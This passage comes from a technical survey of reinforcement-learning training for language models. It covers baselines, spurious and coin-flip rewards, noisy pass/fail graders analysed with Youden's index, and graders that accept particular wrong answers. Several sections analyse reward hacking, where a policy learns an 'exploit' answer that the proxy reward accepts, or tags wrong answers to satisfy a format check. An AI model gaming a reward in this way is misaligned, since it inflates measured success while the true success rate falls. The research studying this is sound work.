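The update rule explains why. The sampled natural gradient changes only the sampled arm's logit, by $\eta(r-b)/\pi(a)$. With a baseline of −1, the worse arm's reward minus the baseline is 0 − (−1) = +1, so sampling the worse arm makes it more likely. The difference for the better arm is +2, and on average the better arm still gains. But a run that draws the worse arm a few times becomes more likely to draw it again. With a baseline of 0.5, the difference for the worse arm is −0.5, so sampling it makes it less likely. The table shows the worse arm's probability after unlucky draws, starting from equal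 probabilities with $\eta=0.5$.

| Draws of the worse arm in a row | Baseline −1 | Baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 38% |
| 2 | 84% | 24% |
| 3 | 91% | 10% |

The chance of drawing the worse arm forever is the product of all the probabilities in the middle column, 0.50 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 and so on. The factors approach 1 so quickly that the product converges to about 0.24 rather than to zero, so about a quarter of runs would never try the better arm. That share is 41% at $\eta=1$ and about 0.2% at $\eta=0.1$, so larger steps are more dangerous.

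Chung and colleagues call the effect of a low baseline committal behaviour, because the policy commits to actions it has already taken. A high baseline has the opposite effect. When $r-b$ is negative for most arms, drawing one of those arms lowers its probability and raises the others, so the policy keeps exploring. This slows learning, and a baseline that is too high can also push the policy away from the best arm after it has found it. For the two-armed problem, Chung and colleagues proved that a baseline more than 1 below $b^*$ can trap the policy on the worse arm. With a baseline within 1 of $b^*$, the policy converges to the better arm. With a baseline 1 or more above $b^*$, the policy gets arbitrarily close to the better arm at some point but is not guaranteed to stay there.

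### Baselines that always find the best arm

Their Theorem 1 states that there is a three-armed bandit in which the minimum-variance baseline has a positive probability of leading the sampled natural gradient to a suboptimal policy, while another baseline with larger variance leads to the optimal policy with probability 1. The bandit has payoffs of 1, 0.7 and 0. The successful baseline, which they call a gap baseline, is any number between the best and second-best rewards. With a baseline of 0.85, for example, drawing the best arm raises its probability, and drawing another arm lowers that arm's probability. The best arm's probability therefore rises at every step, whichever arm the policy draws.

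The minimum-variance baseline $b^*$ fails because it can fall below 0.7, the second arm's reward. For this policy, $b^*$ is an average of the rewards weighted by $1/\pi(a)$, so the rarest arm counts most. If the three arms have probabilities 0.05, 0.94 and 0.01, $b^*$ is 0.17, and drawing the second arm makes that arm even more likely. The average reward is 0.708, so if that is the baseline instead, drawing the second arm makes it slightly less likely.

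A gap baseline requires knowing the two best rewards in advance. The average reward is easier to estimate. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) proves that with the policy's true average reward as the baseline and small enough steps, the sampled natural gradient converges to the best arm with probability 1, from any starting policy and even with noisy rewards. The shortfall in reward shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

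Lower variance can't be the reason, because they show that the variance grows without limit with or without the baseline. What matters is how fast a dominant arm can grow. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy keeps drawing the same suboptimal arm $a$. Without a baseline, its logit grows in proportion to the number of draws, so the probability of trying anything else shrinks exponentially and the policy may never do so. With the average reward as the baseline, the push is proportional to

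$$r(a)-V=\sum_{o\neq a}\pi(o)\big(r(a)-r(o)\big)\le 1-\pi(a),$$

which vanishes as $\pi(a)$ approaches 1. The logit then grows only like $\log t$, and the probability of trying something else shrinks no faster than $1/t$. Because the sum $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots$ diverges, the policy eventually draws every other arm. Once it has drawn a better arm often enough, the average reward rises above $r(a)$ and the dominant arm starts to lose probability.

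The policy can take a long time to reach the best arm. In one simulation with 20 arms, Mei and colleagues started the policy with 88% probability on an arm with a mean reward of 0.95, while the best arm had a mean reward of 0.97 with large noise. The policy's average reward stayed near 0.95 for about 8 million steps before it moved to the best arm.

For a softmax policy, the vanilla gradient avoids permanent lock-in. According to *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021), it converges to the best arm with probability 1, whereas the natural gradient and a normalized policy gradient can both fail to. The vanilla update contains a factor of $1-\pi(a)$, so the updates from sampling an arm shrink as that arm's probability approaches 1. Chung and colleagues proved a similar convergence result for two arms with any fixed baseline, but in their experiments some vanilla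 runs with poor baselines had still not found the best arm when training ended. Language-model training is closer to the vanilla gradient than to the other two, so a bad baseline is more likely to slow learning than to cause permanent failure.

### The same guarantees with a wrong reward

Both groups assume that the reward is accurate and did not test a wrong one, so what follows is an inference from their results. Their proofs use only the reward that enters the update, so they still hold when $r_P$ replaces $r$. The "best arm" is then the answer with the highest proxy reward, and a baseline that prevents premature lock-in makes training reach that answer more reliably, whether or not it is correct.

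In the three-answer example from the previous section, the wrong answer has a proxy reward of 0 and a starting probability of 0.70, the correct answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.25, and the exploit has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.05. With a gap baseline of 0.9, every draw raises the exploit's probability, and every run ends with a success rate of zero.

Without the baseline, and with $\eta=1$, drawing the wrong answer changes nothing because its reward is 0. The first draw of the correct answer raises its probability from 25% to 89%. The first draw of the exploit raises its logit by 20, making its probability almost 1. Multiplying out the probabilities shows that about 82% of runs settle on the correct answer before drawing the exploit, and the other 18% end on the exploit.

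The method that is worse at maximizing the proxy has a much higher final success rate here, but only because the correct answer started out five times as common as the exploit. With smaller steps, runs follow the exact gradient more closely and more of them reach the exploit. With an accurate reward, the same lock-in would stop some runs from finding the best answer. A low baseline makes the outcome depend more on chance, without adding information about which answers are correct.

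No baseline can add that information, because subtracting the same number from every answer's reward leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. Many PPO implementations get their baseline from a critic, a second network that learns to predict the score. A critic trained on proxy rewards estimates $V_P$, so a rising prediction does not show whether the success rate is rising. Even a perfect estimate of $V_T$ would not help. At $t=10$ in the same example, the correct answer has probability 0.40 and the exploit 0.60, with $V_P=0.92$ and $V_T=0.40$. With $V_P$ as the baseline, the natural gradient changes the correct answer's logit by −0.12 and the exploit's by +0.08 on average. With $V_T$, the changes are +0.40 and +0.60. In both cases, the exploit's logit rises by 0.20 relative to the correct answer's.

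A per-prompt baseline removes an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt, such as the arbitrary constant in a fitted reward model, but errors that differ between answers remain in the advantages.

### When reweighting breaks the rule

A baseline normally leaves the expected update unchanged, but it can change it in large training systems. In these systems, the answers often come from a slightly older copy of the policy, or from separate software that computes slightly different probabilities. To compensate, developers multiply each answer's update by $w$, the ratio of the answer's probability under the policy in training to its probability under the policy that generated it. Very large ratios make training unstable, so developers usually cap or clip them. Han and Hu show that when the ratios are capped or clipped, adding a constant to every reward can change the expected update.

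Suppose two answers both have reward 1. The older policy gives each of them probability 0.5, and the policy in training gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The ratios are 1.6 and 0.4, and with these weights the expected update is zero, as it should be for equally good answers. If the developer caps the ratios at 1.2, the expected change in the first answer's logit is

$$0.5\times1.2\times0.2-0.5\times0.4\times0.8=-0.04.$$

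The second answer's logit rises by the same amount, although the reward does not favour it. A baseline of 1 removes this drift, and a baseline of 2 reverses it.

To remedy this, Han and Hu define the target as the covariance between the reward and the weighted gradient, which doesn't change when a constant is added to the reward. If the ratio applies to complete answers, subtracting the group's mean reward is enough to estimate this covariance without bias. If it applies to each token separately, as in PPO and GRPO, subtracting the group mean leaves an additional bias. They remove it with score centering, which subtracts, at each position, the weighted gradient averaged over every token the model could have written there. Here a baseline or centering step corrects an error that capping introduced into the direction of training, but the covariance still uses the proxy reward.

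They also note that longer answers tend to have both larger gradients and higher rewards. This puts the minimum-variance baseline for language models above the mean reward. In Chung and colleagues' bandits, that baseline was typically below the mean, because the arms with high rewards came to have small gradients.

### Rewards that carry no information

A coin flip is the extreme case of a wrong reward. It doesn't depend on the answer, so every policy has the same $V_P$ and the expected policy gradient is zero. Sampling noise still moves the policy, but in no preferred direction, so the average success rate over many runs should stay roughly flat.

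Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report a quite different result in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO and replaced the usual check against an answer key with progressively worse rewards. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table shows its gains after 300 training steps.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
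|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer among 64 samples from the original model | 27.1 |
| An answer matching a deliberately wrong label | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box format | 13.8 |

The coin's bias hardly mattered, since reward probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also led to gains of 15 to 20 points. With a probability of 0, every reward was the same and nothing changed. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse with spurious rewards.

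The covariance rule describes success on the prompt in training, for a policy with separate parameters for each answer. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one problem affects its answers to others. The rule therefore doesn't rule out the result for wrong labels, even though only incorrect answers earned a reward on those training prompts. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong labels were close to the correct value and so rewarded mostly sound reasoning. They also suggest that the labels worked partly as a format reward, because the grader had to find an answer in the response before comparing it with the label.

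The Qwen model's most visible habit was writing Python. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, which the model could not run, so it wrote down its prediction of the output. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for answers in words alone. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% with no training at all. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. The habit therefore explains why Qwen gained and other models didn't, but not how random rewards could strengthen it.

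### Clipping, normalization and memory

Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping. GRPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. It stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction, often 20%, and stops penalizing a token once its probability has fallen by more than that. They reject the explanation that most of the answers that happened to earn a reward were correct, because GRPO subtracts the group mean and so penalizes the unrewarded answers, most of which would also be correct.

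With random rewards, updates raise and lower a token's probability equally often, so the net effect depends on which updates clipping removes. A token that starts at probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012. Above that, clipping removes the upward updates, and the remaining downward updates bring the probability back. A token that starts at 0.9 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.08, but it can reach its lower limit of 0.72. Below that, clipping removes the downward updates, and only the upward ones remain. Clipping can therefore favour tokens that were already likely, whatever the reward.

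To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code, and they tried two changes to the batch sizes that each left a single update per batch. The runs with clipping gained about 21 points, while none of the three alternatives gave a robust improvement over 650 steps. However, runs without clipping varied a lot with the random seed, and some improved substantially by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 revision presents clipping bias as the explanation.

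An independent comparison by Oertell, Zhan and colleagues supports the claim that the algorithm is responsible for the gain but casts doubt on the gain's size. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with four algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and with REBEL, a method that approximates the natural gradient by regression. PPO and GRPO changed accuracy considerably in either direction, and GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They then built a bandit with two arms that have the same average reward. REINFORCE did not drift towards either arm, but GRPO drifted towards whichever arm had the higher initial probability. Since a bandit involves no pretraining or reasoning, the drift must come from the update rule.

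Oertell and colleagues name both clipping and normalization as possible causes. When rewards are coin flips, dividing by the group's standard deviation can't create a drift by itself, because every answer in the group is equally likely to get each normalized score. Those scores sum to zero, so each answer's expected score is zero.

Normalization causes a bias when the arms' reward distributions have different shapes. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.1, and another gives 1 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. In a group of two with one draw from each arm, normalization turns the higher reward into +1 and the lower into −1, however large the difference. The first arm has the higher reward in 80% of these groups, so GRPO favours it even though its average reward is half as large. RLOO keeps the size of the difference and favours the better arm. Larger groups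 weaken the bias because their standard deviations vary less from group to group.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (July 2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated data, meaning that the Qwen models may have seen the test problems before. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues further that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Shao and colleagues' results on newer problems fit this account. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the cutoff for the models' training data, the rewards that did not use the answer key changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and the correct reward had a clear advantage. Memorization and clipping are compatible explanations, since clipping could amplify recall just as it amplifies the use of Python. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) makes a more modest claim about clipping, that under random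 rewards it mainly changes how spread out the policy's choices are.

The starting score is also questionable. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, again without training. Much of the apparent gain from random rewards may therefore come from making up for a poor default prompt.

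The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that anyone testing a new reward run spurious rewards as a control and repeat the experiment on several model families. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, training with the correct reward beat training with a coin-flip reward by only 7.7 points.

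## Graders that make random mistakes

A coin flip accepts correct and wrong answers equally often. Real graders usually do better than that, but they still make mistakes. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what happens when a pass/fail grader makes such mistakes at random. In their model, the grader accepts every correct answer with one fixed probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and every wrong answer with another, the false-positive rate (FPR). The sign of the difference decides whether training raises or lowers the success rate:

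$$J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}.$$

This is Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect grader has $J=1$, a coin flip has $J=0$, and a grader that accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones has a negative $J$.

In the three-answer example, success rose under the natural gradient exactly when the average proxy reward of successful answers, $m_S$, was higher than that of failed answers, $m_F$. With a pass/fail grader, $m_S$ is the TPR and $m_F$ is the FPR, so $m_S-m_F$ reduces to the index $J$.

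### The equation for wrong answers

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a prompt. The average proxy reward is

$$q=(1-p)\,\mathrm{TPR}+p\,\mathrm{FPR}=\mathrm{TPR}-Jp,$$

and since each reward is 0 or 1, its standard deviation is $\sigma(p)=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. With GRPO's normalization, the average advantages in a large group are

$$\text{correct: }\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-q}{\sigma}=\frac{Jp}{\sigma},\qquad \text{wrong: }\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q}{\sigma}=-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}.$$

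Rad and colleagues control $p$ with a single logit $z$, so that $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for the wrong answer and $-p$ for the correct one. Weighting each derivative by the answer's probability and advantage gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=\eta\left[p(1-p)\cdot\frac{-J(1-p)}{\sigma}+(1-p)(-p)\cdot\frac{Jp}{\sigma}\right]=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p(1-p).$$

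A change in $z$ moves $p$ at rate $p(1-p)$, so

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Every factor on the right except $J$ is positive when $0 < p < 1$. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation removes $\sigma$ from the equation but does not change the sign of the right side.

### Positive, zero and negative J

If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards 0 and the success rate rises towards 100%. If $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1 and the success rate falls towards zero. At $J=0$ the expected change is zero, as it is for a coin-flip reward. The only starting points that never change are $p=0$ and $p=1$. At $p=1$ the model never produces a correct answer, so the algorithm has none to reinforce.

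A more accurate grader can have a lower $J$. Suppose 95% of a model's answers are wrong. A lenient grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones is only 42.5% accurate, but its $J$ is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, so training with it raises the success rate. A strict grader that accepts 10% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones is 81% accurate because it rejects most answers and most answers are wrong. But its $J$ is 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, so training with it lowers the success rate.

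Rad and colleagues summarize their result as "rate, not fate". As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up. Their equation also gives the cost in speed. At the same $p$, training with the noisy grader proceeds at

$$J\times\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sigma(p)}$$

times the speed of training with a perfect one. (Later in the paper, they print this ratio as proportional to $1/J$, which is upside down. The factor $1/J$ roughly describes the extra training time.) The second factor matters as well, because it depends on which mistakes the grader makes. The table compares two graders that both have $J=0.5$.

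| Share of answers that are wrong | Grader rejects half of correct answers | Grader accepts half of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69% of full speed | 30% of full speed |
| 50% | 58% | 58% |
| 10% | 30% | 69% |

When 90% of answers are wrong, the first grader accepts only 5% of all answers. Its rewards then have a small standard deviation, and dividing by it enlarges the updates. The second grader accepts 55% of answers, so the standard deviation of its rewards is close to the maximum. Once most answers are correct, the second grader's rewards have the smaller standard deviation, and its updates are enlarged more.

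The reversal also affects the last stage of training. The remaining error eventually shrinks like $1/t^2$ if the grader never rejects a correct answer, as it does with a perfect grader, but only like $1/t$ if the grader rejects even a few. At the slower rate, cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as much training in total, instead of a little over three times as much. So even when both graders lead to the same end point, a run with a realistic training budget can stop well short of it.

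### Many correct and wrong answers

A prompt usually has several correct solutions and many wrong ones. Rad and colleagues group answers that follow the same line of reasoning and give each group its own logit. Let $y_i$ be the share of correct answers that belong to group $i$, and $z_j$ the share of wrong answers that belong to group $j$. The equation gains one factor:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2\Big(\sum_i y_i^2+\sum_j z_j^2\Big).$$

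The new factor is always positive, so the sign of $J$ still determines the direction of learning. The factor equals 2 when there is one group of correct answers and one of wrong answers, and 0.2 when there are ten equally common groups of each, so learning is slower when answers are more varied.

Within each category, the vanilla gradient affects common answers most. If $J$ is positive, the correct group that started out most common grows relative to the other correct groups and eventually displaces them, while the wrong groups even out because the most common one loses the most. Training with a noisy grader can thus raise the success rate while reducing the variety of correct solutions, and a perfect grader has the same effect.

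### The coding experiment

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 problems for training and 594 for validation. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then randomly flipped some of the verdicts at chosen rates. They trained with GRPO for 1,410 steps, using eight answers per problem and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times. Validation always used the unflipped verdicts.

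The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows the success rates after training next to rough estimates from the equation. The estimates treat all the problems as one prompt with a starting success rate of 12.8%, and use the learning rate that makes the estimate for perfect grading match the measured value.

| Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ | Success from the equation | Measured success |
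|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% (fitted) | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 16.5% | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.4% | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.3% | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 12.8% | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 12.4% | 0.16% |

Success changed in the direction given by the sign of $J$, and barely changed when $J=0$. In the two rows with $J=0.3$, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones, as the equation predicts for a model that is usually wrong. Rad and colleagues connect this difference to the $1/t$ and $1/t^2$ rates, but those rates predict the opposite, that late in training the model should learn faster with the grader that never rejects a correct answer. These runs were still at an early stage, where $\sigma$ favours the other grader.

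The equation fits the last row badly. With $J$ at only −0.1, it predicts a loss of less than half a point over the same period, yet the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model may write longer answers, more of which exceed the length limit. The training software gives those answers zero reward even if they were on the way to being correct, which would lower $J$ further. They did not test this explanation. The result supports the predicted direction of change, but something outside the equation must explain its speed.

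The experiment also does not test the claim about end points. After 1,410 steps, the runs with positive $J$ ranged from 14.6% to 20.8%, and Rad and colleagues take no position on what longer training would have produced.

### Runs that come closer to a plateau

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) provide better evidence on later performance in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each. The reward was the share of tests an answer passed, or −0.25 if the answer contained no code block. In their main experiment, they either inverted the test results for all 16 answers to a prompt, with probability $\epsilon$, or left them all unchanged. This gives $J=1-2\epsilon$. Inversion reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so each answer's advantage, averaged over the random draws, is $1-2\epsilon$ times its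 true value.

The untrained model scored 0.487 on the 90 validation problems. The table gives the average of two evaluations late in training, over three to six runs per setting.

| Groups inverted | $J$ | Late score | Share of the clean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | 99% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | 99% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | 95% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | 79% |
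| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 | below the untrained model |

In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the runs with $J=0.3$ achieved less than half of the clean gain, whereas here the runs with $J=0.4$ achieved nearly all of it. We would expect this from "rate, not fate" if the clean runs had levelled off and the slower ones had time to catch up. However, the intervals are fairly wide. At 20% noise, the true difference from clean training could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

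Whole-group inversion is also a mild form of noise, because the comparisons between answers in a group are either all preserved or all reversed. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted the grades of 10% of answers individually, as Rad and colleagues did, the final score was 0.863, compared with 0.883 for whole groups and 0.884 for clean grading. Both kinds of noise have $J=0.8$, but individual flips scramble the ranking within a group. The size of this difference is uncertain because only two runs used individual flips.

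Plesner and colleagues also tested 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates, with each rate between 5% and 50%. They ran each combination with one random seed and report its highest validation score. Every combination with $J$ of at least 0.4 peaked between 0.869 and 0.906. At $J=0$, with both rates at 50%, the peak was 0.781, far above the untrained model's 0.487. This seems to contradict the prediction of no improvement.

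The way the reward and the score work explains most of the contradiction. The noise did not affect the −0.25 penalty for a missing code block. At $J=0$, an answer with code had an average reward of 0.5 whether or not the code worked, so training still taught the model to include code. Early answers often ran out of space before reaching any code, so the model could improve a lot just by including it more often. We cannot tell from the records how much of the improvement came from this and how much came from better programming.

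A peak score also doesn't show later declines. In the main experiment, the four runs with 50% noise had an average peak of 0.599, but their late average was 0.355, with a standard deviation of 0.339. Some runs had collapsed and others had not, as we would expect from undirected drift in so few runs. Because the peak is only each run's highest score, it can't show whether a $J$ of zero leaves performance unchanged on average.

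The grid also can't show which kind of mistake is worse. For each group, one random draw determined whether all the correct results were failed, and another determined whether all the incorrect results were passed. If only one of these happened, every answer with code got the same score, so the group gave no information about correctness. If both happened, the results were inverted. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of any of these outcomes.

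Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *The Illusion of Diversity*, a paper mainly about exploration. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO, with three runs per setting, and measured its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 48.4% with perfect grading, 47.8% when the grader rejected 10% of correct answers, and 46.8% when it accepted 10% of wrong answers. Both faulty graders have $J=0.9$. The equation for $p$ also implies that accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting correct ones when most answers are wrong. In training runs on the same data with their own method, between 29% and 45% of answers were correct. The runs with perfect grading varied by about half a point, so the 0.6-point loss from rejecting correct answers is hard to distinguish from chance.

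How much noise hurts in practice is still unsettled. Plesner and colleagues cite a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2026), which argues that noise harms performance in mathematics.

### Random flips and a format check on the same task

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, compared random grading mistakes with a systematic one on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Before training, OLMo-2 1B solved 18.3% of the test problems with three worked examples in the prompt. Hou then trained it for 80 steps under three rewards: exact grading, exact grading with 10% of verdicts flipped, and a check that the answer contained the required tags, whatever was inside them.

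| Training reward | Runs | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (three examples in the prompt) | – | 0.183 |
| Exact grading | 1 | 0.444 |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 2 | 0.421 and 0.459 |
| Format only | 2 | 0.260 and 0.225 |

The flipped grader did no measurable harm. Flips turn the expected reward into $(1-2\epsilon)r_T+\epsilon$, and GRPO's normalization removes the constant but not the scale. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the flipped rewards, which random flips do not shrink in proportion to $1-2\epsilon$. Hou instead explains the result by saying that normalization removes both. By the equation for $p$, 10% flips should slow this model to between 72% and 80% of full speed.

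A slowdown of that size would have been hard to see. On a separate validation set, the exactly graded run improved by only one point between steps 60 and 80, so losing a quarter of the training would lower the score by about a point. The two runs with flips differ by almost four points. Hou also credits the Adam optimizer, which rescales updates and could compensate for part of the slowdown. At 30% flips, where $J$ is 0.4, the slowdown was visible. By step 60, two runs had achieved 61% and 83% of the clean gain on the validation set.

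Flips matter much more when the grader chooses among finished answers than when it is used in training. Hou drew 32 answers per question from the untrained model and had each grader pick one. The picks were correct 77.2% of the time with exact grading, 53.1% with 10% flips, and 28.7% with 30% flips. Training averages its updates over 256 verdicts per step and over many steps, so independent mistakes partly cancel, whereas a choice among 32 answers can go wrong if the grader accepts a single wrong one.

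The format check is a grader with its own $J$. Before training, essentially all correct answers and about 93% of wrong ones had the required tags, so $J\approx0.07$. Because $J$ was positive, the success rate would have kept climbing slowly towards 100% if both acceptance rates had stayed fixed. But the model learned to put tags on its wrong answers too. Once 97% of answers had the tags, $J$ was down to about 0.04 and the reward could rise by only three more points. When every answer has the tags, $J$ is zero and correctness no longer affects the reward.

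This can easily go unnoticed. In the first version of Hou's experiment, the validation code reused the training reward, so the format-only runs appeared to have an accuracy near 100% throughout.

### The assumption behind a fixed J

Rad and colleagues' result on end points assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted, however the policy changes. They state the first half of this assumption as "block symmetry", meaning that all correct answers have the same expected advantage as each other, and so do all wrong answers. Under this assumption, the grader's errors don't make training favour one wrong answer over another, and changing which wrong answers the policy produces can't raise their average acceptance rate.

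Experiments with random flips satisfy this assumption because the experimenter chooses which grades to flip without regard to the answer's content. They test whether training averages out such mistakes, but not whether real graders make them. Plesner and colleagues say that their noise does not model persistent blind spots. For example, a test suite that never checks negative inputs will accept the same faulty program every time.

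Rad and colleagues allow the two rates to change during training, and the equation still gives the direction of change at each moment. But a positive $J$ at the start no longer guarantees how training ends. In the three-answer example, if we read the proxy rewards as acceptance probabilities, $J$ starts at 0.73 and reaches zero when exploits make up four fifths of the remaining wrong answers.

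## Graders that accept particular wrong answers

If a grader always passes a particular wrong answer, the policy can learn to give that answer, whereas random grading mistakes give it nothing to exploit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses training with a grader that returns 1 for every correct answer and for a fixed set of wrong ones (the accepted errors), and 0 for all other answers.

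Let $p$ be the probability that the grader accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong; both letters had other meanings in the previous section. The average proxy reward $V_P$ is then $p$, and the success rate $V_T$ is $p(1-q)$. Since correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, $V_P$ doesn't depend on $q$.

### Two forces on the share of accepted errors

Differentiating $V_T=p(1-q)$ gives

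$$\frac{dV_T}{dt}=(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}-p\,\frac{dq}{dt}.$$

Success therefore falls when $p\,dq/dt$ exceeds $(1-q)\,dp/dt$. Moya and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that gradient flow produces reward hacking exactly when this happens at some moment in training. For example, when $p$ and $q$ are both 0.8, an extra point of acceptance adds 0.2 points of success, and an extra point of $q$ removes 0.8 points. Success doesn't fall when $q$ rises if acceptance rises fast enough to offset it.

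Proposition 3.2 explains what makes $q$ rise. Let $s_C$, $s_E$ and $s_R$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of three groups: correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. Each gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes its group more likely fastest. The gradient of $p$ can be written in two ways, as $p[(1-q)s_C+q\,s_E]$ or, because the probabilities sum to 1, as $-(1-p)s_R$. Averaging the two with weights $1-p$ and $p$, and multiplying by $s_E-s_C$, gives

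$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)\Big[(s_E-s_C)\cdot(s_C-s_R)+q\,\|s_E-s_C\|^2\Big].$$

Moya and colleagues call the first term correctness-to-hack leakage and the second hack bias. Hack bias is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so the more common they are, the more strongly the update reinforces them. Leakage is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. When leakage is negative, it counteracts hack bias and can outweigh it.

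### The one-half threshold

Moya and colleagues' simplest example is a tabular softmax policy with one correct answer, one accepted error and one rejected answer. The leakage is then −1 and the hack bias is $2q$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q}=p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

When a grader accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's share of their combined probability, $p$, grows only if it is already above one half. Both answers have the same advantage, $1-p$, but the vanilla policy gradient multiplies this advantage by each answer's probability, so the more common answer's logit rises faster.

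To find when success falls, we also need the speed of acceptance, which is the squared length of the gradient: $dp/dt=p^2(1-p)^2(2-2q+2q^2)$. Substituting both rates into the condition of Proposition 3.1 and simplifying gives

$$p\,(2-2q+2q^2)>2-q.$$

Success falls once $p$ is above about 0.71 at $q=0.8$, or above 0.92 at $q=0.6$. For success to fall, accepted errors have to outnumber correct answers, and the grader has to be accepting most answers already.

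Which answer is more common at the start also determines how training ends. If $z_C$ and $z_E$ are the logits of the correct answer and the accepted error, then $e^{-z_C}-e^{-z_E}$ stays constant during the flow. So as acceptance approaches 100%, the larger logit grows without limit while the other stays bounded.

| Starting probabilities (correct, accepted error, rejected) | Success under the vanilla gradient | Success under the natural gradient |
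|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 70% | Rises to 17%, then falls towards 0% | Rises towards 33% |
| 20%, 10%, 70% | Rises towards 100% | Rises towards 67% |

Under the natural gradient, answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, so $q$ never changes. Success can't fall, but it can't exceed $1-q$.

The threshold applies to single answers. If each group contains many answers, the vanilla gradient increases $q$ when

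$$\frac{\sum_{a\in E}\pi(a)^2}{\sum_{a\in E}\pi(a)}>\frac{\sum_{a\in C}\pi(a)^2}{\sum_{a\in C}\pi(a)},$$

where $E$ and $C$ are the sets of accepted errors and correct answers. For example, suppose one exploit has probability 10% and thirty different correct solutions have 1% each. Only a quarter of accepted answers are wrong, but the exploit's logit rises ten times as fast as any correct solution's, so its share grows.

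### Shared features can remove the threshold

Moya and colleagues first studied shared parameters with a bandit in which each answer's logit is a weighted sum of four fixed features plus a constant. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct answers, 16 accepted errors and 16 rejected answers. The first two features averaged 1 and −1 for correct answers, 1 and 1 for accepted errors, and 0 and $m$ for rejected answers, where $m$ is a number the researchers varied. The other two features averaged zero.

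At the start of training, the leakage is $-2(1+m)$ and the hack bias is $4q$, so the share of accepted errors grows when

$$q>\frac{1+m}{2}.$$

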